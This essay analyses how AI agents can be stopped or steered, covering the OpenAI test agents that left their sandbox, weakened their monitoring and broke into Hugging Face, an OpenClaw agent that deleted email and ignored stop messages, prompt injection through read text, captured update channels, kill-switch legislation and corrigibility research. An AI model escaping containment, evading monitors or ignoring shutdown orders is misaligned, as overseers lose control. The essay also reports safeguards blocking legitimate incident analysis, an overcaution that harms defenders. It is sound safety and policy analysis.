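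A steering channel can normally also stop an agent, but with an AI agent this works only if the model follows the instruction, and models sometimes don't. The table therefore counts a channel as a stop only if it can stop the agent regardless of what the model does.

| Channel | Stop, steer or both | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's servers | Both: the provider can cut off an account or change the model | The provider, or the company if it runs its own model |
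| Credentials, such as passwords and digital keys | Stop: the issuer can cancel them | Each service that issued one, and the company's IT staff |
| Gateway to tools, a program that passes on the agent's requests | Stop, or both if it can also change what the tools send back | The company or its gateway supplier |
| Standing instructions, which the agent gets before every job | Steer | The company's staff, and anyone who can edit a file the instructions refer to |
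| Software updates | Both | The software's maker |
| Text the agent reads | Steer | Anyone who can write a web page, email or file that it will open |

The model provider's channel has the widest reach. If the provider cuts off an agent's access to the model, the agent can't choose its next step. Replacing the model with a new version changes the behaviour of every agent that uses it. A company can control this channel itself by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines.

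Cancelling a credential stops the agent from using one service but not others. A short-lived credential is also a lease, because access ends unless the credential is renewed. A thief can use a stolen credential to act in the agent's name, though not to control the agent, and the service's credential check won't distinguish the thief from the agent.

The text an agent reads is the hardest channel to close. A model receives its owner's instructions and a web page as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest. The purchasing agents have to read suppliers' pages to do their job, so every supplier has a weak and unreliable way to steer them.

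Outsiders control at least part of most of these six command channels, though the company's staff may think of their own server as the only one. The company can decide which channels to add and how well to protect the ones that come with the agent.

### Stops for sale

Software firms now sell some of these stops as products. MuleSoft offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that works at the gateway between agents and their models. Staff can use it to block a single request, one conversation, one agent or every agent that a customer runs. MuleSoft justifies the narrower settings by saying that most platforms can stop an agent only by shutting down the system it runs on, which also takes healthy agents on that system offline. In November 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) introduced an "AI Kill Switch" that controls access to AI models, and described it as a foundation for coordinated containment of agents.

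A company can cut an agent off from its model without the model's cooperation. But the conventional program that holds the agent's credentials may still finish jobs it has already received, so a company that wants a complete stop should cancel those credentials too. The stop also fails if the agent can reach a model by a route the gateway doesn't cover.

MuleSoft promises that staff can undo a stop with one command, so they would lose only a few seconds if their suspicion was mistaken. If this works in practice, it is an advantage, because people who fear the consequences of a mistaken stop tend to wait too long. But the command restores only the agent, and can't recover, for example, a supplier's offer that expired during the stop.

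An intruder who captures the console could use the easy restart to release an agent that staff had quarantined, or could freeze every agent the customer has. MuleSoft's product keeps a tamper-evident record of who intervened and when, which should help staff reconstruct an attack but won't prevent one.

### Three weeks without a stop

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is probably the best-documented case of AI agents that needed stopping. Members of Congress proposed a kill-switch bill afterward. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards to see their full abilities and relied on a sealed environment to contain them.

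The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over a shared service, took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
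| 7–8 July | Testing resumed, and agents got back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which cut off their access |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI therefore let the testing run for 22 days after the first decision not to stop it, apart from a short break in early July. It found the connection a week after Hugging Face cut the agents off and four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

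Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the agents' first recovered action to the early hours of 9 July and gives a total of 17,613 actions. That is at least about 150 an hour until Hugging Face ended the campaign on 13 July. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the public models and datasets its users rely on. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

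OpenAI ran the models and the test, so it could have stopped both at any time. Unlike the signallers at Otłoczyn, it had a command channel, but the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know how significant the agents' message board was, although another team had seen it in use in May. The incident supports Premise 1, that a channel stops harm that limits would miss, only with the added condition that someone recognises the harm.

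Cancelling the credentials on 5 July was a weak stop, because agents found another way onto the internet within about a day of testing resuming. Stopping an agent also does not remove what it has made or copied. On 19 July a different model, in a separate test, found key material that earlier agents had left and used it to give itself administrator access, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

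Tighter limits would probably have helped as well. OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its public products allow, and the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join the message board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. A smaller budget might have prevented much of the trouble without anyone sending an order. But it would also have made the test less useful for its purpose, which was to find out what the models could do with plenty of time.

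Better standing instructions might have done even more. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that attempts to break into computers outside the assigned task could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. That is impressive for a steering channel, but it still leaves some attempts that a stop mechanism would have to handle.

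### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. The monitors page staff at any hour. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This changes what happens when responders are uncertain. On 27 June the responders correctly traced the alert to a security test and let it continue. Under the new rule, that explanation would not have been enough to let the test continue, because the alert was genuine. But the rule might not have applied, because it covers only the most severe alerts and this one came from an ordinary security tool.

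The alert on 19 July better illustrates how much a pause within half an hour could help. It came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. A pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for its own security monitoring tool. But responders needed time to work out which activity had caused the alert before they could pause it. OpenAI is building tools to halt tests by type of agent, type of work or task, which should make that easier.

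OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

Finding every copy took longer than stopping the first ones. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible. They later found another version, still in light use, and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. A company that uses agents from several suppliers could easily take longer.

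OpenAI also plans to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually to have fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. That would have suited this case, where the agents worked through a weekend. But a false alarm that nobody answers at night would also end work that a person might have let run. In a laboratory test, the loss is mostly time and computing, so the rule seems well worth having. It would be a bad rule for agents that manage a hospital's drug supply, unless another system could take over when they paused.

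These controls fail if an agent disables the monitor first, and OpenAI reported in 2026 that some agents had weakened their own monitoring. On 19 July agents read monitoring credentials, which points to the same weakness. The intruder in these cases has so far been a person, but an agent with enough access could capture the channel meant to control it. The purchasing company's spending limits would still hold, because its bank enforces them.

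The incident also led commercial AI providers' safeguards to block legitimate security work. When Hugging Face's staff sent records of the attack to the providers' models for analysis, the safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and got through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The block did no lasting damage, but only because the defenders had another model they could run themselves. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready, and adds that this isn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

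### A request is not a stop

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing until she approved, but it started deleting email.

Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog, reproduces Yue's explanation and describes a screenshot of the exchange. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. She ended the run by going to the Mac mini that hosted it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). The public evidence is mostly her own account, but she had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her.

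Yue thought the size of her inbox had caused the problem. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the agent replaces it with a shorter version, and in her case that version left out her instruction to wait for approval. A standing instruction is a poor safeguard if the agent's own software can drop it. A limit in the email account, such as permission to read messages but not delete them, would have remained in place.

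The messages she typed had the same weakness because they were requests, which the model had to read and act on. Shutting down the program on the Mac mini worked regardless of what the model did.

OpenClaw now aborts a run when someone sends a message consisting only of one of the phrases listed in its *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. All three of Yue's messages are on the list, so if the agent had worked that way in February, the run should have ended at 6:01. By default, other messages sent during a run steer the agent. "Please stop" is on the list, but "please stop deleting my email" isn't, so it would probably reach the model as advice. A large red stop button would be better, because a frightened user is unlikely to remember which phrases work.

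The list also has a gap, because OpenClaw tells users to end a background process by asking the agent that started it. This is again a request, which would be least reliable when the agent is already ignoring its owner.

### Amazon Q and Moltbook

Outsiders have also got into the channels that steer AI agents. In July 2025 an intruder inserted code into Amazon Q, a coding assistant that programmers can add to their editing software. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, then sent the tampered version to customers as a normal release. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the problem to an access token with overly broad permissions.

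The intruder wanted to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) records that the added code tried to call the Amazon Q agent on the user's machine but failed because of a syntax error. AWS found no changes to customers' systems. It cancelled the credentials, withdrew the tampered version, released a clean one and told everyone to remove the old one.

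Customers were unharmed because the intruder made a typing mistake, much as the Saudi refinery was lucky that Triton tripped its safety controllers. Like M.E.Doc and SolarWinds, this was a captured update channel. The difference is that a coding agent already has permission to change files and run commands, so an intruder who can give it instructions may not need to supply any malware.

AWS's coding agents have also had other security flaws. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS acknowledges that text in a malicious file could lead the agents to run some commands without asking the user. *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), also from AWS, describes a flaw in software that the assistant relies on, which could run commands from a project's settings files once the user had agreed to trust the project. Researchers or AWS found these flaws, and neither bulletin is evidence that anyone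 used them to do harm. The flaws show that many files on a programmer's computer can work as a steering channel.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026, exposed far more agents at once. Its founder had an AI write all the code. A misconfigured database let anyone read and change its contents, including the access keys of about 1.5 million registered agents. 404 Media reported that anyone could take control of the agents and post whatever they wanted. A researcher at the security company Wiz found that he could pose as any agent and edit any post, according to Fortune (2026).

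The keys gave control of the agents' accounts on Moltbook, and nobody showed that they also gave control of the agents themselves or their owners' computers. But agents read the site's posts, which anyone could rewrite. The private messages also contained keys for other services that some agents had shared with one another.

Moltbook also had a stronger channel for steering agents. Willison pointed out that its setup file told OpenClaw agents to fetch a page of instructions from the site about every four hours and follow them, and he hoped that nobody would ever compromise the site. Such a page puts the website in the same position as a botnet's update server. There is no public evidence that the faulty database let anyone change the page.

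Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* records three hours and twelve minutes between the first message to Moltbook's maintainer and the last fix, with several partial fixes in between. That is fast for a security repair, but the agents were set to check the instruction page every four hours. If someone had altered the page for that long, and the agents' checks were evenly spread over time, about 80% of them would have fetched the altered version before the repair.

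The number of agents at risk was probably much smaller than 1.5 million. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of 88 agents each, and the site had no way to distinguish an agent from a person running a script. An owner's agents often have access to the same email and files, so the smaller number makes little difference to an intruder, but it greatly changes any estimate of *L*, the loss from capture.

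Known harm was small in both the AWS and Moltbook cases. It isn't quite fair to judge the case against channels weak by comparing these incidents with the actual break-in at Hugging Face. AWS avoided greater harm because of someone else's error, and Moltbook because researchers promptly reported the security hole. Both companies had also made avoidable mistakes with permissions. The evidence so far supports Premise 3, that channels do get captured, but there is very little evidence about how much harm a capture of AI agents would cause.

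### Stop messages for other people's agents

A website's owner may want to stop somebody else's agent, for example one that is collecting personal data from the site. The owner can't reach the agent's model or cancel its credentials elsewhere, but does control the text it reads on the site. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether a message on a web page could make such an agent stop.

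Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 harmful tasks and 250 benign ones, which agents carry out on copies of websites isolated from the internet. The researchers put one of four kinds of message on the second page each agent opened. They counted how many harmful runs stopped as soon as the agent reached the message, and how many benign tasks agents still completed. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with the messages labelled by letter.

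| Message | Harmful runs stopped at once | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does not apply | 78.66% |
| A | 52.90% | 0.80% |
| B | 49.96% | 22.00% |
| C | 31.88% | 1.60% |
| D | 6.12% | 48.39% |

Every message that stopped many harmful runs also ruined most of the benign ones. Message D preserved the most benign work, mainly because it hardly stopped anything, but it still reduced that work by 30 percentage points.

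The stopping rates understate how well the messages worked, because the model refused some harmful tasks before it saw a message. Among runs that reached the message, the best result in the study was 98%, with a different model, Grok-4.3. Results varied widely between models. Averaged over all four messages, GPT-5.2 stopped in 46% of these runs and Google's Gemma 4 in 9%. The messages worked much less well on agents whose operators had prepared them to resist.

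Lee and colleagues also tested the benign tasks on only one model and ran each combination once, so small differences between messages may not mean much. They made sure that every agent that got far enough saw the message, whereas on a real site some agents would never open the right page. But the fall from 79% to 22% or less, for the only three messages that stopped many agents, is too large for these problems to explain.

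The trade-off would be worse on a real website than in the table, because most visiting agents are presumably harmless. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a site and ten are harmful. Message B would stop about five of the ten. Of the 990 harmless agents, about 779 would finish their tasks without the message, but only 218 would finish with it. The site would lose about 561 legitimate visits, or 112 for each harmful agent stopped. Poland's railways had about 32 false stops for each accident that radio-stop prevented, but a falsely stopped train was moving again within minutes, whereas an agent that gives up on a task may not come back.

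A site could reduce the damage by placing the message only on pages where harm is most likely, such as those for payments, account settings or bulk downloads. Lee and colleagues suggest this partial remedy, which seems sensible. The site would turn away fewer customers' agents, but it would still stop agents that were about to pay.

If anyone can send a stop signal, however it is worded, an attacker can use it for a denial of service, an attack that makes a system unusable for the people entitled to use it. WannaCry had this weakness, and the purchasing agents would too if they obeyed any stop message they read. A supplier could halt them before they reached a competitor's page, and so could a stranger who left a comment under a product.

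Making agents more selective about whom they obey would fix this, but it would also make stop messages in web pages useless. After the Hugging Face incident, in which one agent hesitated but went ahead when another agent told it to, OpenAI began training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. A model that has learned this well should ignore a stranger's order to stop, just as it should ignore a stranger's order to delete files. Stop messages therefore depend on a weakness that AI companies are trying to remove. Lee and colleagues regard them as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated way to tell agents what they may do.

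Until then, website owners can stop an agent by refusing it service, which doesn't depend on the agent reading anything. Hugging Face ended the July break-in by cutting off access to its own systems, without knowing whose agents were involved or which model they used. A shop can block an account or limit how many records one visitor can download.

The purchasing company can also let its agents respond to strangers' stop messages without letting strangers halt all buying. An agent that reads such a message on a supplier's page could pause that one purchase and ask a member of staff, but obey an instruction to stop all buying only if it came through the company's own gateway. A malicious supplier could then delay only purchases from its own page, which it could already do by taking the page down.

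## Who is entitled to give the order

The purchasing company's gateway can check that a stop order came from the company, but not whether the sender had a good reason. Capture by someone entitled to give the order is harder to recognise than a break-in, because the order is genuine and people may disagree about its purpose.

### Two models go offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, the company received a letter about both versions from the US Commerce Department.

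Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before supplying either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees but left Americans in the United States free to use the models.

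They lost access too, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company's other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on a government list use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the letter.

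The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified this. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Outsiders can check Anthropic's claim more easily because several of those models are public, but both accounts come from parties to the dispute.

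Even a channel that can only stop a system gives its holder some power to change it, because whoever decides when the system can restart can ask for something in return. In this episode, Anthropic made two changes before the controls ended, and both may well be good ones. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also flags more harmless requests than before, and it promised the government more early access to future models.

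### Was the order legitimate?

The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from particular countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Export law also covers the "release" of technology, but someone using Fable 5 sends it text and gets text back without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

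The government could answer that a foreign rival might ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework plausible on its face but found it far from clear that remote use counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law was inadequate.

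The government's motive is harder to judge. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic in a separate dispute. Both facts are reasons to suspect that officials were punishing a company they disliked, but neither proves it. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the order may have been a legitimate response to a security concern or a disproportionate one, but rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

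The June order may therefore have been a correct stop, a false stop or a capture of the channel by someone entitled to use it. Anthropic had to comply before anyone could find out which. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, eleven days after the letter, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu uses the June order to argue for his own bill. Washington had to improvise, he says, with a trade law that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, and "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July.

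The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Each company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and graduated measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version, but the final rules could leave those measures out. Emergency orders have a firmer limit, because the action must be proportionate to the incident.

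| Question | June directive | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What must happen first? | The letter named no incident | A "covered incident" |
| What can the order require? | A licence for every foreign user | Anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown |
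| Who must hear about it? | The company, by confidential letter | Congress, and users where practicable |
| When does it end? | "Until further notice" | The bill sets no end date |

Frazier considers it dangerously unclear who would give the order and when that would be justified. The bill is clear about who, but less clear about when. Covered incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown order, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, an AI system's concealment of something from a monitor, and loss of control, which includes pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Concealment and loss of control have no minimum level of harm. If an agent hid one trivial mistake from its monitor, that would count as a covered incident, and the Secretary would have to decide what response was proportionate.

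The definitions may also exclude both incidents that inspired the bill. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also points out that OpenAI had not released the model involved. The bill covers systems offered to third parties. In the other incident, researchers had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, which by itself is not on the list of covered incidents.

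Yet *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, presents the bill as a response to both. The bill also does not limit the use of export law, so a future Commerce Secretary could send the same letter again.

A company that objects to an emergency order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and has to obey in the meantime. The Secretary, who gave the order, then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that receives an order on a Monday morning and petitions on Wednesday may therefore wait until the next Monday for an answer. It can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives no right of appeal to a hospital or bank that lost the service.

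Most companies would probably obey. Ordinary violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order carries fines of up to $20 million a day. A company that barely met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the fine for defying an emergency order could be nearly 15 times that revenue.

The bill sets no security requirement for the shutdown capability. It doesn't specify who on a company's staff may use the switch, how to protect it, or how to confirm that an order came from the Secretary. The Secretary could perhaps cover this in the rules, or in the voluntary shutdown standards due within 180 days. But Viasat and Kaseya had strong commercial reasons to protect their channels and lost control of them anyway, so Congress should put at least a basic security requirement in the law. It could also make each order expire like a lease,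 perhaps after two weeks, unless the Secretary renewed it with reasons.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. A rival bill on oversight of advanced AI, the FRONTIER Act, focuses on transparency, audits and incident reports. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Moran has separately proposed that developers report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, compared with 15 in the kill-switch bill.

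Feldgoise and colleagues also link to a Senate bill (S. 5417), another House bill from Representative Kean, and an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September to advance the creation of a kill switch. Hale (2026), however, reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government has rejected calls for a kill switch. The headline's warning is about superintelligences "created in the US", and a British order would have little force over a model running on American servers.

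### Is a required switch a backdoor?

A backdoor is a deliberate way round a system's normal protections. Critics who use the word for kill switches make some or all of these claims:

- A law requiring a switch adds a way into AI systems that would not otherwise exist.
- Attackers will look for it, and some will eventually get in.
- Banks, power grids and water systems will depend on AI agents, so shutting them down would do great damage.
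- The switch wouldn't stop a rogue AI anyway.

O'Grady makes the first three claims, citing the Clipper Chip as a precedent. Bambauer and Nguyen make the fourth in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They imagine an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers.

The claim that a mandate creates a new way in is weak for models that run on their maker's servers. Anthropic cut off all users' access to two models within hours, though no law had required it to build a switch. Under the bill, the Secretary would send an order and the company's own staff would carry it out, so the Secretary would not get a password or a button. The Clipper Chip, by contrast, gave the government its own guaranteed access to each device.

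For hosted models, then, the mandate mainly gives an official a clear legal power to demand a shutdown that the company can already carry out. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use that power. This is a risk, though not mainly the one that the Clipper Chip comparison suggests, because an outsider would still have to break into the company or deceive its staff. Lieu cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported making companies keep the ability to shut down their systems, but as his office describes it, the question did not cover who should be able to order a shutdown.

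The backdoor claim is much stronger for chips. In an August 2025 statement, Nvidia rejected kill switches in its products as single points of failure. A chip in a customer's building may have no remote switch today, so a law requiring one would create a channel where none existed. Nvidia also rejected the comparison with phones that their owners can erase remotely, because the owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it. Lieu uses the same phone example to show that kill switches are ordinary. The Stryker attack gives some support to both positions, because an intruder used an ordinary business feature to attack the company.

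The same reasoning applies to a model that customers run on their own machines. Its developer can't stop those copies now and would have to build a way to do so into each one. The bill mostly avoids this problem because it covers systems that companies offer through a hosted service or something similar. But the Secretary can revise the definitions every year.

The prediction that some attackers will get in is well founded, because intruders have already captured many update and management channels. How much damage they could do is less certain. In June, customers lost Anthropic's two strongest models but could still use its others. The loss still mattered to some of them, and CEPA argues that a measure intended to stop cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them. Shutting down agents that ran a city's water supply would be far worse, which is a good reason to require backup systems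 instead of only requiring the Secretary to consider them.

O'Grady also asks which foreign government would want American agents that Washington can order shut off. The June order strengthens that concern. But Washington issued that order without a kill-switch law, so defeating Lieu's bill would do little to reassure those governments.

### Cutting the power

Bambauer and Nguyen's scenario, in which the AI has locked out its controllers, is a fair objection to any switch that depends on the provider's own computers. The obvious alternative is to cut the electricity, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do so quickly within the law.

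Colgan and colleagues list six responses in order: detect the problem, revoke the agent's credentials, shut down the model, shut down the data centre, cut the data centre's network connections, and disconnect it from the grid. Each can fail for its own reason. For example, the developer may not control every copy, and blocking a data centre's connections requires reaching many private companies, any one of which might miss a route.

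Cutting grid power is a particularly weak backstop because data centres have their own generators and batteries. In two recent events, on-site backup kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so an agent could be in many smaller, less visible places. If a company refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts.

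The report's main example is an agent that a mid-sized firm has built on a licensed model and runs in rented space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and feeds the firm false logs. The model's developer has no control over the agent or the machines it runs on. Lieu's bill probably wouldn't cover the firm, because few mid-sized firms earn $500 million a year from one AI system. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

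These conclusions assume that the agent can't quickly move elsewhere. If it can, cutting the power at one site is unlikely to work. A shutdown that needs a judge, a utility and a building manager is too slow to be a good emergency stop, but it is a reasonable last resort because it is hard for a single official or intruder to misuse.

### Agents that accept correction

Lutnick's order reached Anthropic's staff, who could read it, object in public and ask lawyers about it. An order sent straight to an agent may not pass through anyone who can do these things. In that case, how the agent should respond depends partly on how its makers have taught it to treat orders in general.

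In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They argue that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist correction, because an agent that is off can't finish its work. A corrigible agent would let its programmers change it or switch it off, and would not deceive or manipulate them. It would also repair its off switch if it broke, or at least report the fault, and make sure any new agents it created were correctable too.

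This is difficult to build into an agent that maximises a score. If the agent gets 10 points for finishing its purchases and none for being switched off, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. If it gets 12 points for being off, it has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by frightening its owners. The paper examines a scheme that gives the agent exactly the points it would lose by being switched off, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown. But such an agent also has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into the agents it creates. None of the proposals the paper considered met all of its requirements.

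Those requirements assume that the people who control the switch are the agent's own programmers. Nayebi's agents put deference to people ahead of every other aim, which raises the same question of which people they should obey.

### The off-switch game

An agent might instead accept an off switch because it is unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) shows how, using a model in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it doesn't know how much the action would be worth to them.

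Suppose a purchasing agent thinks a deal has a 60% chance of making the company $1,000 and a 40% chance of losing it $1,000. If it buys without asking, it can expect to make $200 on average. If it switches itself off, it makes nothing. If it waits, a manager who knows the deal's true value will approve it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, which is worth 60% of $1,000, or $600. Waiting is the best choice. In general, if *U* is the uncertain value of acting and *E* means the average,

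*E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)*.

The left side is the value of letting a well-informed person decide, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. The gain from letting the person decide disappears if the robot is already certain whether the action is good, and shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the manager gets 40% of decisions wrong, waiting is worth only $200, and the agent does just as well by ignoring the manager.

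In the game, the person at the switch is always the one the robot is supposed to benefit, but the same calculation can include an impostor. The table shows how likely an impostor has to be before the purchasing agent would do better to act alone, assuming the real manager never makes a mistake.

| What the impostor does | Average result with an impostor in charge | Deferring stops paying when the chance of an impostor exceeds |
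|---|---|---|
| Stops every deal | $0 | 67% |
| Stops good deals and approves bad ones | −$400 | 40% |
| Orders the agent to waste its $2,000 daily limit | −$2,000 | 15% |

An agent should therefore obey a stop order even from someone it seriously doubts, but be much surer of anyone who gives it new instructions. The exact figures depend on the example, and they would reverse for a machine that is dangerous to stop. The agent also has to estimate the chance that the sender is an impostor, and a skilled impostor would try to keep that estimate low.

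### Obedient agents and coups

A commander can be illegitimate without being an impostor. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a small group, including one that already leads a government or an AI company, could use AI to seize power. Past coups have needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Leaders who could replace such people with AI systems would no longer need their consent.

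The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties secretly built in by their makers, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Perfectly obedient agents make the first danger worse. Every safeguard that keeps outsiders from giving orders also makes the agents more dependable for an insider who wants to misuse them.

No one has carried out a coup this way, so the argument rests on how past coups worked and on a prediction about how much of the work AI will do. The historical part is persuasive. The prediction matters mainly for armies, police forces and government offices, where leaders would have to replace a large share of the staff with AI before refusals by the remaining people stopped being a threat.

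Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid their models from helping with coups and to check them for hidden loyalties. They also want more than one group to have access to the strongest systems. Such a ban requires a model to refuse some orders even from people who are properly in charge of it.

### Refuse, but don't resist

Anthropic tries to reconcile the two in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The document describes how Claude should behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Claude should generally not undermine legitimate human oversight, but it may decline to take part in something it considers seriously wrong. It must never help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power.

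The document also covers a compromised chain of authority. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, for instance, or that an employee is training it without authorisation, it should withdraw its help and become passive. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. A model may not follow these instructions under pressure.

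A passive agent still has to judge who is legitimate in order to decide when to withdraw its help, but passivity limits what it may do based on that judgement. Suppose one in every 10,000 commanders is illegitimate, and an agent judges correctly 99% of the time. Among 10,000 commanders, it will probably identify the illegitimate one, but it will also wrongly suspect about 100 legitimate ones. If it refuses to work for the commanders it suspects, those 100 or so lose some work and complain, but if it resorts to sabotage or evades shutdown, they lose control of their agents.

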